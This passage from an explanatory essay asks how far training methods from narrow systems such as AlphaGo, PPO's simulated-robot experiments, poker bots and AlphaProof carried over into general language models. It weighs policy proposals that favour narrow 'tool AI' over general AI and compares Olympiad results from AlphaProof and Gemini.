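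If Graepel is right, the argument that little was passed on is no reassurance about the future, because the largest spillover from AlphaGo may still lie ahead. Graepel has left Google DeepMind to try to bring it about. He says he left because the leading laboratories are betting on scale and radical ideas can be harder to pursue inside a large organization. If so, a laboratory can own a narrow method for ten years and not use it in its general models, for reasons unrelated to whether it would work. The method may also not work in those models. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 and gave up on it.

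### How *The Bitter Lesson* supports both sides

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, and by a wide margin. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs with more understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep improving as computation grows. The lesson is bitter because researchers had put their own knowledge into the losing programs.

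Someone who thinks general models owe little to games can point out that the cause in this account is cheaper computation. Researchers in speech and vision reached the same result independently of Go. On this view, Go was one more example of a general trend that language would have followed anyway. The dates offer some support, since OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, a month before Sutton published the essay.

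Sutton's essay supports the case for spillover just as well. If the method that wins in each field is the one that uses the least human knowledge, the program that finally masters Go will contain very little about Go, and other researchers can use its method elsewhere. Successful narrow research would tend to produce portable methods even if nobody intended it. Half of Sutton's main examples are board games, so games supplied much of the evidence for his lesson. A laboratory that learned the lesson from Go might have spent money on scale sooner than one that had to learn it from work on text.

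Both readings accept that general methods work best. They disagree about whether success in one field speeds up progress in the next, or whether each field advances separately as computers improve. Sutton's examples can't settle this because they show the order of events, not what would have happened without one of those events.

### Narrow tools without general AI

The second view is that if narrow systems can provide the better medicines, cleaner energy and safer roads that people want, society need not accept the risks of general AI to get them. Its best-known supporters differ on what to keep and what to avoid.

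K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed the most detailed version at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) looks at how people produce and use AI systems, and objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. Research and development produces systems that perform tasks, which Drexler calls services. As AI automates more of that work, creating new services becomes a service too. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could do, including improving AI itself, without any single system pursuing broad goals. Drexler concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value".

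A service in this sense can be much broader than a Go program. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a safe and potentially superintelligent service, and he notes that translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text. He argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge of the world. A large language model used only for translation might therefore qualify as a service, even though the model itself is general. Drexler is defending general capability without a general agent, which is a weaker position than building only narrow systems.

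Drexler expects some research to serve both purposes. In one chapter he argues that the technologies that could enable general agents would also enable comprehensive services, and he recommends using them for the services. He later warns that the services could make dangerous general agents easier to develop. His answer depends on the order of events. In the report's abstract, he predicts that self-modifying agents will become easier to build but less useful, and that they will probably appear in a world that already has other kinds of superintelligent capabilities. That world would presumably be better able to deal with them.

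Drexler also separates basic AI research from applications that act in the world, and argues that basic research can move very fast without sacrificing safety. Someone who fears spillover would disagree, because they think the danger builds up in basic research. Much depends on whether the services that protect people arrive before the agents that threaten them, and shared research speeds up both.

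Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, proposes a different boundary. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in only one or two of these can be a powerful tool that people still control. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games brilliantly and without supervision but does nothing else. Aguirre would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems, and impose the strictest liability on systems that combine all three properties.

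These measures apply to finished systems and to the computation used to build them. A better training method, whatever field it came from, would let a developer get more capability from the same permitted computation. Narrow research could therefore make a fixed cap on computation less effective every year, even if everyone obeyed it.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in an October 2024 essay that countries should compete to develop "tool AI" instead of artificial general intelligence. He defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and he wants governments to set safety standards that a product must meet before sale. His definition depends on whether people can control a system, so it classifies products and not the research behind them.

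The institute also organized the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The accompanying text welcomes innovative AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring, but it is only a few sentences long and does not mention research that could serve both tools and superintelligence. Anyone who turned the statement into law would have to decide whether "development" covers a new training method tested only on chess.

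### Pressure towards agents and general models

Gwern Branwen's influential 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* objects that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to approve every step, so a competitor whose system acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. The essay adds that agents learn faster because they can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Even a company that only wants good predictions may therefore end up building an agent to make them.

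Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to automate a great deal, but denies that it gives them much reason to hand over strategic decisions. He also expects that asking a person for advice will often be economical, and that people can monitor AI research from outside its fastest loops. Both views can be right about different decisions. For example, a company may let a system run thousands of experiments without approval and still decide what the experiments are for.

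Gwern's argument concerns agency, which is separate from generality. AlphaZero chooses its own moves without approval, but it can't do anything outside its games. Competition could make narrow agents like this widespread without crossing Aguirre's boundary, because they would still lack generality. The argument is a stronger objection to Tegmark's proposal, which depends on people staying in control.

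Hassabis argues that fundamental breakthroughs, such as limitless clean energy or cures for diseases that nobody yet understands, require general systems. He calls DeepMind's scientific models impressive but "highly specialized". He says a general system could find connections between subjects and propose new hypotheses, as the best scientists do. As evidence, he cites the co-scientist, which analyzed decades of literature and independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing.

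That example shows a general system catching up with human scientists, but not that narrow tools would have failed to help them. AlphaFold is a strong example for the other side. It solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting protein structures, and more than three million researchers now use its database. Those researchers themselves make the connections between subjects. Supporters of narrow AI can accept that this is slower and say that the safety is worth the delay. Hassabis has to show that some discoveries would never come this way, or would come so late that the delay is worse than the risk, and he doesn't attempt this in his essay.

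He also expects future general systems to use specialized tools, and gives the example of a model that calls on AlphaFold to find a protein's structure. Narrow work can strengthen general models in this way without any transfer of methods, because the finished tool becomes part of the general system. A tool like AlphaFold, which helps biologists in any case, therefore stays separate from general AI only if no one builds general models.

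### Why one view can be true without the other

Graepel thinks that language models lack the essential part of AlphaGo, but he wants to build a general reasoner that has it. He accepts much of the first view, but the second would not serve his aim. Drexler's position is nearly the reverse. He expects the same technologies to serve both narrow services and general agents, but still thinks that people can choose the services. Evidence that much passed from game-playing AI to language models would weaken Graepel's argument but barely affect Drexler's.

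Neither view, if true, removes the need for the other. Even if general models took nothing from AlphaGo, a ban on general AI might still fail, because companies can build general models from text and computation alone. If the ban worked and everyone built only narrow tools, research on those tools would still produce new methods for training and search. Those methods would shorten the time a group needed to build general AI if it later broke the ban or governments lifted it.

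Papers, code and developers' testimony can help show what general models took from narrow systems. It is harder to know whether the same methods would have appeared without the narrow work. The older parts Dean points to and the falling cost of computation Sutton describes both suggest that many would have, but neither shows whether it would have taken another month or another five years. A long delay would make narrow research matter for safety even if every method was bound to appear eventually. The parties also disagree about whether anyone can govern research separately from the systems it produces. Drexler would let basic research run fast and control its applications, while Aguirre and Tegmark would restrict dangerous systems and keep the useful ones. If methods pass easily from narrow systems to general ones, a government that wants to slow general AI has to choose between leaving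 narrow research alone and restricting work whose direct products harm no one.

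## Whether language models took their methods from narrow systems

To call a method absorbed rather than reinvented, one needs three kinds of evidence:

1. Language models use the same algorithm as the earlier narrow work, or a version of it with changes that one can list.
2. A citation or a shared author shows how the algorithm could have got from one to the other.
3. The algorithm matters to the result, so a language model trained without it is clearly worse.

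Each kind of evidence for borrowing is weak on its own. Two teams can write the same equation because both read the same older paper, researchers cite plenty of work they never use, and an algorithm can move between fields and have little effect there. If the algorithms match but nothing connects the teams, the later team more likely reinvented the method than borrowed it. A method that developers knew about but left out does not count as borrowed. If developers keep their algorithms secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they borrowed a method.

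### The transformer's origin in translation

Google researchers built the transformer, now standard in language models, to translate sentences. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of what they had read, which made them slow to train and poor at connecting distant words. In a transformer, every token can draw on all the others at once. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. For the word "it", for example, the network can put most of the weight on the noun that "it" refers to.

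In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues tested the transformer on translation from English into German and French. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it beat the best previous English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

The transformer passes all three parts of the test. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, used half of the design and cited the transformer paper, and the T in GPT stands for transformer. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT paper, had built a neural translation system at Google in 2014. On the third part, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that transformers predicted text better than older word-by-word networks of the same size, especially late in a long passage. The design has lasted. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive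 self-improvement*, a podcast discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, calls the transformer plus reinforcement learning (RL) the current recipe.

Translation software is about as harmless as a Go program, so GPT's use of a network designed for translation is a clear case of a harmless narrow task supplying a method to general models. The transfer was also easy, because translation is already a language task. GPT's developers changed the training data and the training goal more than the network. The case proves that spillover happens, but it provides little evidence about whether methods from game-playing programs transfer too.

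### Policy gradients, from simulated robots to DeepSeek-R1

The RL in that recipe has a longer history. Ronald Williams published the REINFORCE rule in 1992, long before AlphaGo used a version of it. After each attempt, the rule adjusts a network in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a)

Here R is the reward, π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the adjustment that would make that action more probable. The baseline b is the expected reward. Subtracting it removes a lot of noise without changing the average direction of learning. The difference R − b is called the advantage. Williams derived the rule for neural networks in general, so a developer who uses it is not taking a method from a narrow system.

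REINFORCE needs new attempts for every adjustment, because repeated steps on old attempts can wreck the policy. At OpenAI, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made it safer to take several steps on the same attempts. Their method, PPO, maximizes the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the system took it. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 and training has already made it 1.5 times as probable. The formula counts this as 1.2, and making the action more probable would not raise that value, so training stops increasing its probability. If training has instead halved the action's probability by mistake, the formula uses the unclipped 0.5 because it is smaller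 than the clipped 0.8, and training can still correct the error.

Schulman and colleagues developed PPO on harmless tasks that took little computation. They compared versions of the formula on seven simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit on the size of the change, it averaged −0.39, because training failed badly on one robot, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30, although a more complicated algorithm scored best at the end of training in 28.

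Five years later, OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback. John Schulman co-wrote both the PPO and InstructGPT papers, and Patel introduces him in an earlier interview as the leader of the work that created ChatGPT. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the other half of the method, learning a reward from people's comparisons, on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, also worked on InstructGPT.

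PPO also contributed to the result. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Fine-tuning on written examples explains part of this preference, but people also preferred the PPO models to models that had only this fine-tuning. In 2023, other researchers showed that a simpler method, DPO, could learn from the same comparisons without trial and error, so PPO may not have been essential.

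PPO therefore counts as a method that language models absorbed from narrow systems, but it didn't come from AlphaGo. It improves on an earlier method that Schulman had also tested on simulated robots. The team wanted a general algorithm and used the robots to measure its performance, not because anyone needed a simulated robot.

DeepSeek then simplified PPO. To supply the baseline, PPO normally trains a second network, called a value model or critic, which predicts the reward from an unfinished attempt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that the critic is typically as large as the model being trained. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as inspired by PPO and very similar in form, but with two sets of model weights in memory instead of three. It samples several answers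 to the same question and gives each the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If a model writes four answers and the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of a correct answer becomes more probable, and every token of a wrong one less probable.

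| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success gets more weight, and the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on the convention used to compute the standard deviation. Programs that divide by one less than the group size would give ±0.87 in the first row.

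DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, in early 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a language model specialized in mathematics, and used it a year later for its general reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL with no fine-tuning on human examples. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program checked the final answers and the format. Over 10,400 steps, RL alone raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

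The increase doesn't show that PPO's own contribution was important. In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in the original experiments. The allowed range for ρ is then −9 to 11, and the lower limit has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Clipping had made the difference between success and failure on simulated robots, but DeepSeek almost turned it off. The company warns that a low ε removes the learning signal from many tokens and a high one can make training unstable. Without the critic, and with such loose clipping, the method is close to the 1992 rule with a group average as its baseline. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) observes that plain REINFORCE also does unexpectedly well on language models.

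Clipping matters more when the attempts are out of date. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that kept learning while slow attempts were still running, so parts of an attempt could come from older versions of the model. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but a stricter rule, which ignores any token whose ρ leaves the permitted range, kept it stable. Other companies have also changed the clipping, and *APPO* (2026) lists versions from ByteDance and MiniMax, two Chinese companies. The number of engineers adjusting this part of PPO suggests that they find it useful, though the best setting for text is far from the best setting for robots.

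### Learning from one's own best answers

AlphaZero improves by training its network to imitate the moves its search finds, which are better than the network's first suggestions. Anthony, Tian and Barber published the same idea under the name expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). In their system, a slow tree search (the "expert") finds good moves in the board game Hex, and a fast network (the "apprentice") learns to copy them. The improved network then guides a stronger search. The paper appeared in May 2017, a month after DeepMind had submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature*, so the two teams found the method independently.

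In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues applied a similar loop to language models with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For the problems the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and the improved model starts again at step 1.

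A model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly.

The STaR paper names expert iteration as an inspiration, which confirms the influence. But STaR changed the algorithm in an important way by removing the search. In expert iteration, search makes the output better than the network's own first choice, and AlphaZero's search can promote a move to which the network assigns a very low probability. STaR improves the output by discarding failures, so apart from the hints it can only reinforce reasoning that the model already writes some of the time.

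Someone could also have arrived at STaR from the 1992 REINFORCE rule alone, without knowing about the work on Hex or Go. Fine-tuning only on correct answers is the same as using REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. For the four answers above, STaR would give weights of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which ignores the two failures. GRPO gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, so it learns to avoid them.

DeepSeek presents R1 partly as a contrast to this work. According to the R1 paper, STaR-like methods fine-tune a model on its own successful reasoning, while R1-Zero applies RL directly to the pretrained model. The finished R1 does both. In R1's third stage, as described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the partly trained model writes many answers. DeepSeek keeps the best, mixes them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tunes the model on them. This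 stage is very close to a single round of STaR.

The loop of generating, selecting and imitating therefore passed from board games to language models, but without the tree search that had driven it. RL on verifiable rewards, which produced R1-Zero's large gain, comes more directly from PPO. Antonoglou's description of AlphaZero's loop in the Sequoia Capital interview is broad enough to cover both methods, so it can't show that anyone took either from AlphaZero.

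### Why tree search failed at DeepSeek

DeepSeek did try to copy AlphaZero more completely. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the company's path from GRPO to R1 and lists Monte Carlo tree search as one of two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned early. The other was a model that scores each step of an answer.

The R1 paper says AlphaGo and AlphaZero inspired DeepSeek's attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek prompted the language model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning so that the search could branch between them. It used the search to look for answers to a set of questions, guided by a value model it had already trained. It then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, as in AlphaZero's loop but with reasoning steps in place of moves.

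DeepSeek's search ran into two problems as the training grew. The first was the number of possible continuations. On competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. Even with a vocabulary of only 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, compared with 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves in Go. Most of those texts are gibberish that no trained model would propose, so the number exaggerates the difficulty. But nobody can list every possible next step in an argument the way a Go program can list every legal move. DeepSeek therefore limited how many continuations the search could add at each point. If the limit excluded the good ones, the search settled on an answer that was better than its neighbours but not correct.

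The second problem was the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its mistakes misdirect the search, and the language model then learns from poor results. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to keep improving. One reason appears elsewhere in the R1 paper, where DeepSeek explains why it preferred GRPO to PPO. In a long chain of thought, the language model often revises earlier steps, which may contain mistakes it later corrects, so an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final one. Go is different because a position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, apart from the history needed to apply the rule against repeating positions.

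DeepSeek warns that its failure with MCTS doesn't prove the approach can't work, and it limits its conclusion to training. MCTS can still improve a finished model's answers when paired with a value model trained in advance. R1 has room for such improvement, since it solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt but found a correct answer to 90.0% within 64 attempts.

Microsoft researchers got the full loop to work on a smaller scale that same month. Their *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both of DeepSeek's problems. Each step of a solution included Python code, and the search discarded any step whose code did not run, which removed many bad continuations. The value model learned only to prefer steps that often led to correct answers over steps that rarely did, so it did not have to give each step an exact score. After four rounds, the method raised a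 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 58.8% to 90.0%.

That is a large gain, but a model can reach the same level without tree search. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size and family on answers written by R1, and it scored 92.8% on a set of 500 MATH problems. That model had the advantage of a far larger teacher, whereas the rStar-Math models were trained mostly on their own solutions after a larger model helped with the first round. The rStar-Math method also needs steps that a computer can run, so it suits calculation better than law or history.

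Research on tree search for text predates R1 and has continued since. The *'AlphaGo' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, includes a 2020 paper that applied Monte Carlo tree search to machine translation. *DeepSearch* (2025) proposes the same method to overcome a bottleneck in training on verifiable rewards, and cites the 2016 AlphaGo paper. Researchers clearly adopted tree search in experimental language models, but R1 shows that a leading general model could do without it.

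### The return of value models

DeepSeek's problem with value models looks less serious in 2026. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after R1, developers of open models largely gave up value models, also called critics, because these used a lot of memory and gave unreliable estimates. Several groups have since brought them back, mainly for agents that work through long tasks.

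The most important example is GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.AI. Hou and colleagues developed part of its training method, which uses a critic and one attempt per task instead of a group of attempts. Waiting for a whole group is inefficient when some attempts take far longer than others. To make the critic reliable, they trained it on much more data beforehand, updated it twice for every model update, and froze the part of the network that had made its training unstable.

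In tests on a smaller model, the method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same clipping rule. In tests of repairing real software, it scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0%. When the team replaced the critic with a running average of recent rewards for each task, the scores fell well below those of the full method, so much of the gain came from the critic.

These critics do nearly the same job as AlphaGo's value network. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, describes its critic's task as predicting an attempt's final score from its beginning. AlphaGo used its predictions to choose moves, whereas the agents use theirs only in training, as the baseline b in Williams's rule.

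A baseline can be inaccurate without doing much harm. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the critic's predictions about later parts of an attempt. At λ = 1, it uses only the real final reward and subtracts the critic's estimate as a baseline. A bad estimate then makes learning noisier but doesn't push it in a wrong direction on average. *T1* uses this setting. DeepSeek had also found that PPO works better at this setting, doing almost as well as GRPO at λ = 1 but much worse at the usual 0.95. In a tree search, by contrast, a bad estimate changes what the model writes. Critics can therefore work in training even when value-guided search fails.

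Wei and colleagues qualify the recent enthusiasm. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO usually led when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the computing time. With 2,048 attempts, the two performed equally well, but GRPO took 18 to 29% less computing time. Hou and colleagues used 128 attempts, where PPO's critic helps most. But GRPO needed more attempts to catch up on longer tasks, and agents' tasks are getting longer.

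Most of those runs used two simulated control problems, a swinging pendulum and HalfCheetah, the same runner on which PPO had failed without clipping in 2017. The team used them to measure exactly how a critic changes the direction of learning, which would be too expensive with a large model. They then found a similar pattern in language models, which suggests that narrow tasks are still an inexpensive way to study how to train general models.

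Critics meet all three conditions for absorption. Hou and colleagues and *T1* both calculate advantages with a formula that Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated robots. Both cite PPO or build on it directly, and the critic improves the result. Like PPO itself, the method came to language models through work on robots and Atari rather than Go. The general idea of a value function is much older than any of these systems.

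### From poker to o1

Noam Brown's career is the best-known possible link between game research and today's reasoning models. At Carnegie Mellon, Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player poker in 2017. At Meta, he worked on ReBeL, which combined self-play and search for games with hidden information. He also worked on Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. In 2022, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Brown moved to OpenAI in 2023 and announced a plan to make the methods from poker and Diplomacy "truly general". OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

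Brown himself emphasizes a finding more than an algorithm. In a 2024 TED talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Other researchers had been putting nearly all their computing power into training. He concluded that they should also use much more computing power when running a system, and he presented o1 as an example.

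Some of this is easy to check. The dates fit, o1 does improve with more inference compute, and Patel's podcast interview *Noam Brown* (2026) introduces Brown as one of the foundational contributors to what became o1.

OpenAI has never published the algorithm it used to train o1. It probably didn't come from the techniques that made Libratus strong, because those compute a strategy that an opponent can't exploit, and a maths problem has no opponent. DeepSeek's R1 also matched o1 on AIME 2024, with 79.8% against 79.2%, without explicit search. R1's answers grew longer during training because longer reasoning earned more reward, although DeepSeek had not told it to use more tokens.

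OpenAI could also have learned the value of inference compute from its own work on text. In 2021, two years before Brown arrived, Cobbe and colleagues at the company had a language model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem and a second model pick the best. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger. Brown may still have persuaded OpenAI to invest in the idea sooner or more heavily. That would be spillover through a person and a finding, but outsiders would need internal documents or colleagues' testimony to confirm it. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 had shown that long reasoning worked, so R1 isn't an independent test.

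It is also unclear whether newer models search explicitly. Brown describes their reasoning as a monologue in which they work through cases and rule out possibilities. This resembles a search but needs no separate tree. He now works on systems of many agents, which he calls a way to scale inference compute in parallel. One such system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with 10,000 agents that produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Such a system needs a way to divide agents among approaches, as MCTS divides simulations among moves. OpenAI could have borrowed a rule for this from game research, or the agents might discuss it among themselves.

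### Verdicts and the limits set by secrecy

The clearest evidence comes from companies that publish their methods, above all DeepSeek and Z.AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full training algorithms of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models, including Gemini in its Deep Think mode, use critics, learn from tree search or search when they answer. The open models are an imperfect guide to the closed ones, because a company with more computing power may be able to run a search that DeepSeek gave up. The best available description of common practice is *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which presents PPO and GRPO as two widely used choices for training reasoning models.

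| Method | Narrow origin | Present use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Machine translation | Almost all large language models | Absorbed |
| REINFORCE | None; general theory from 1992 | Basis of PPO and GRPO | Absorbed, but not from narrow work |
| PPO | Simulated robots and Atari games | InstructGPT; modified versions in many reasoning models | Absorbed |
| GRPO's group baseline | A language model specialized in mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 and many open models | Absorbed, from a system that was already a language model |
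| Critics in training | Simulated robots and games | GLM-5.2 and other open agents | Absorbed; unknown in closed models |
| Imitating one's own improved outputs | Hex and Go | STaR and one stage of R1 | Absorbed without the tree search |
| MCTS | Go | Small mathematical models; DeepSeek tried it and gave up | Not taken up in R1; unknown in closed models |
| More inference compute | Poker and Go, but also earlier work on text | o1, R1 and later reasoning models | Unknown |

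## AlphaProof and the general models that overtook it in mathematics

Mathematics comes closer than any other subject to a direct test of spillover, because one company attempted the same contest with a narrow system and then with a general one. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. In July 2025, it tested a version of Gemini, its general model, on that year's problems and got a better score. If the research behind AlphaProof helped Gemini, some trace of it should appear in how the company built that version.

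Gemini had also improved in other ways that year, and nobody trained a version without the AlphaProof research for comparison. The closest thing to a control is OpenAI's own general model, which reached the same score in the same month.

### Proof as a game for one player

*AlphaProof Paper*, by domrigby, summarizes an explanation of AlphaProof by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both MuZero and AlphaProof. The system treats proving a theorem as a game in which the position is an unfinished proof. Each move is a tactic, which is a step in a Lean proof, such as starting a proof by induction. A network suggests tactics, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores where they lead. AlphaProof wins when Lean confirms that nothing remains to be proved.

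The search needed an addition that Go doesn't require, because some tactics split a theorem into parts that must all be proved. Induction, for example, requires proving that the claim holds for 0 and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. AlphaProof therefore scores a split by its hardest part. If the case of 0 is nearly certain to succeed but the other part has little chance, the whole split gets a low score and the search tries other tactics.

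AlphaZero made its own training games, but a prover needs a supply of theorems, and people had written very few in Lean. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model and used it to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, so the model must have written many versions of a typical problem. Mistranslations probably did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them and can still train on a problem that a translation error has made false.

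AlphaProof's language model suggested proof steps and was trained on each proof or disproof that the search found and Lean accepted. This training made the model able to solve harder problems, and it continued for weeks before the contest.

AlphaProof also kept learning during the contest. It generated variations of each problem it attempted, tried to prove them, and learned from its successes until it found a full solution to the original. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, stays fixed during a match.

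### Silver in 2024

Experts translated the six problems of the 2024 Olympiad into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned full marks, for 28 of 42 points. This was a silver-medal score, one point below the gold threshold, which 58 of 609 contestants reached.

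The systems' speed was much less impressive. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others, while contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. The language model suggests additions to the figure that might help. In the 2024 problem, it suggested a new point that formed a right angle with two existing ones, which exposed several pairs of similar triangles. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 83% of Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first AlphaGeometry.

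Before the 2025 IMO, it was reasonable to expect AlphaProof to stay ahead. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* suggested that its proof checker might make it easier to scale up than other systems. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the RL that made general models good at mathematics relied heavily on problems with short answers. The IMO requires proofs, and AlphaProof had a reliable reward for a whole proof, which general models lacked. On the 2025 USAMO, a similar American contest, the best general model solved two of the six problems.

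### Gold in 2025, without Lean

Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's Gemini had solved five of the six problems perfectly at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
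| Form of the problems | Formal translations by experts | The official text |
| Form of the proofs | Formal languages such as Lean | Ordinary language |
| Longest time on a problem | Three days | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Medal standard | Silver | Gold |

OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems, also in ordinary language and under the same time limit. The company hired three former Olympiad medallists to grade each proof, and they agreed that all five were correct.

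Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, to show that the scores exaggerate how far general models had come. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 is rated 40. The five problems that the general models solved in 2025 are rated between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve is rated 50. Because no 2025 problem fell between 25 and 50, the contest could not show whether Gemini matched AlphaProof at its best.

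AlphaProof's approach also remained competitive. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with Aristotle, a system that writes formal proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a fine-tuned proof-search model with Monte Carlo tree search and a separate process for informal reasoning. So in July 2025 general models had matched specialized provers on easy-to-medium problems, and the evidence that they had overtaken the provers came a year later.

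### Two accounts from inside Google DeepMind

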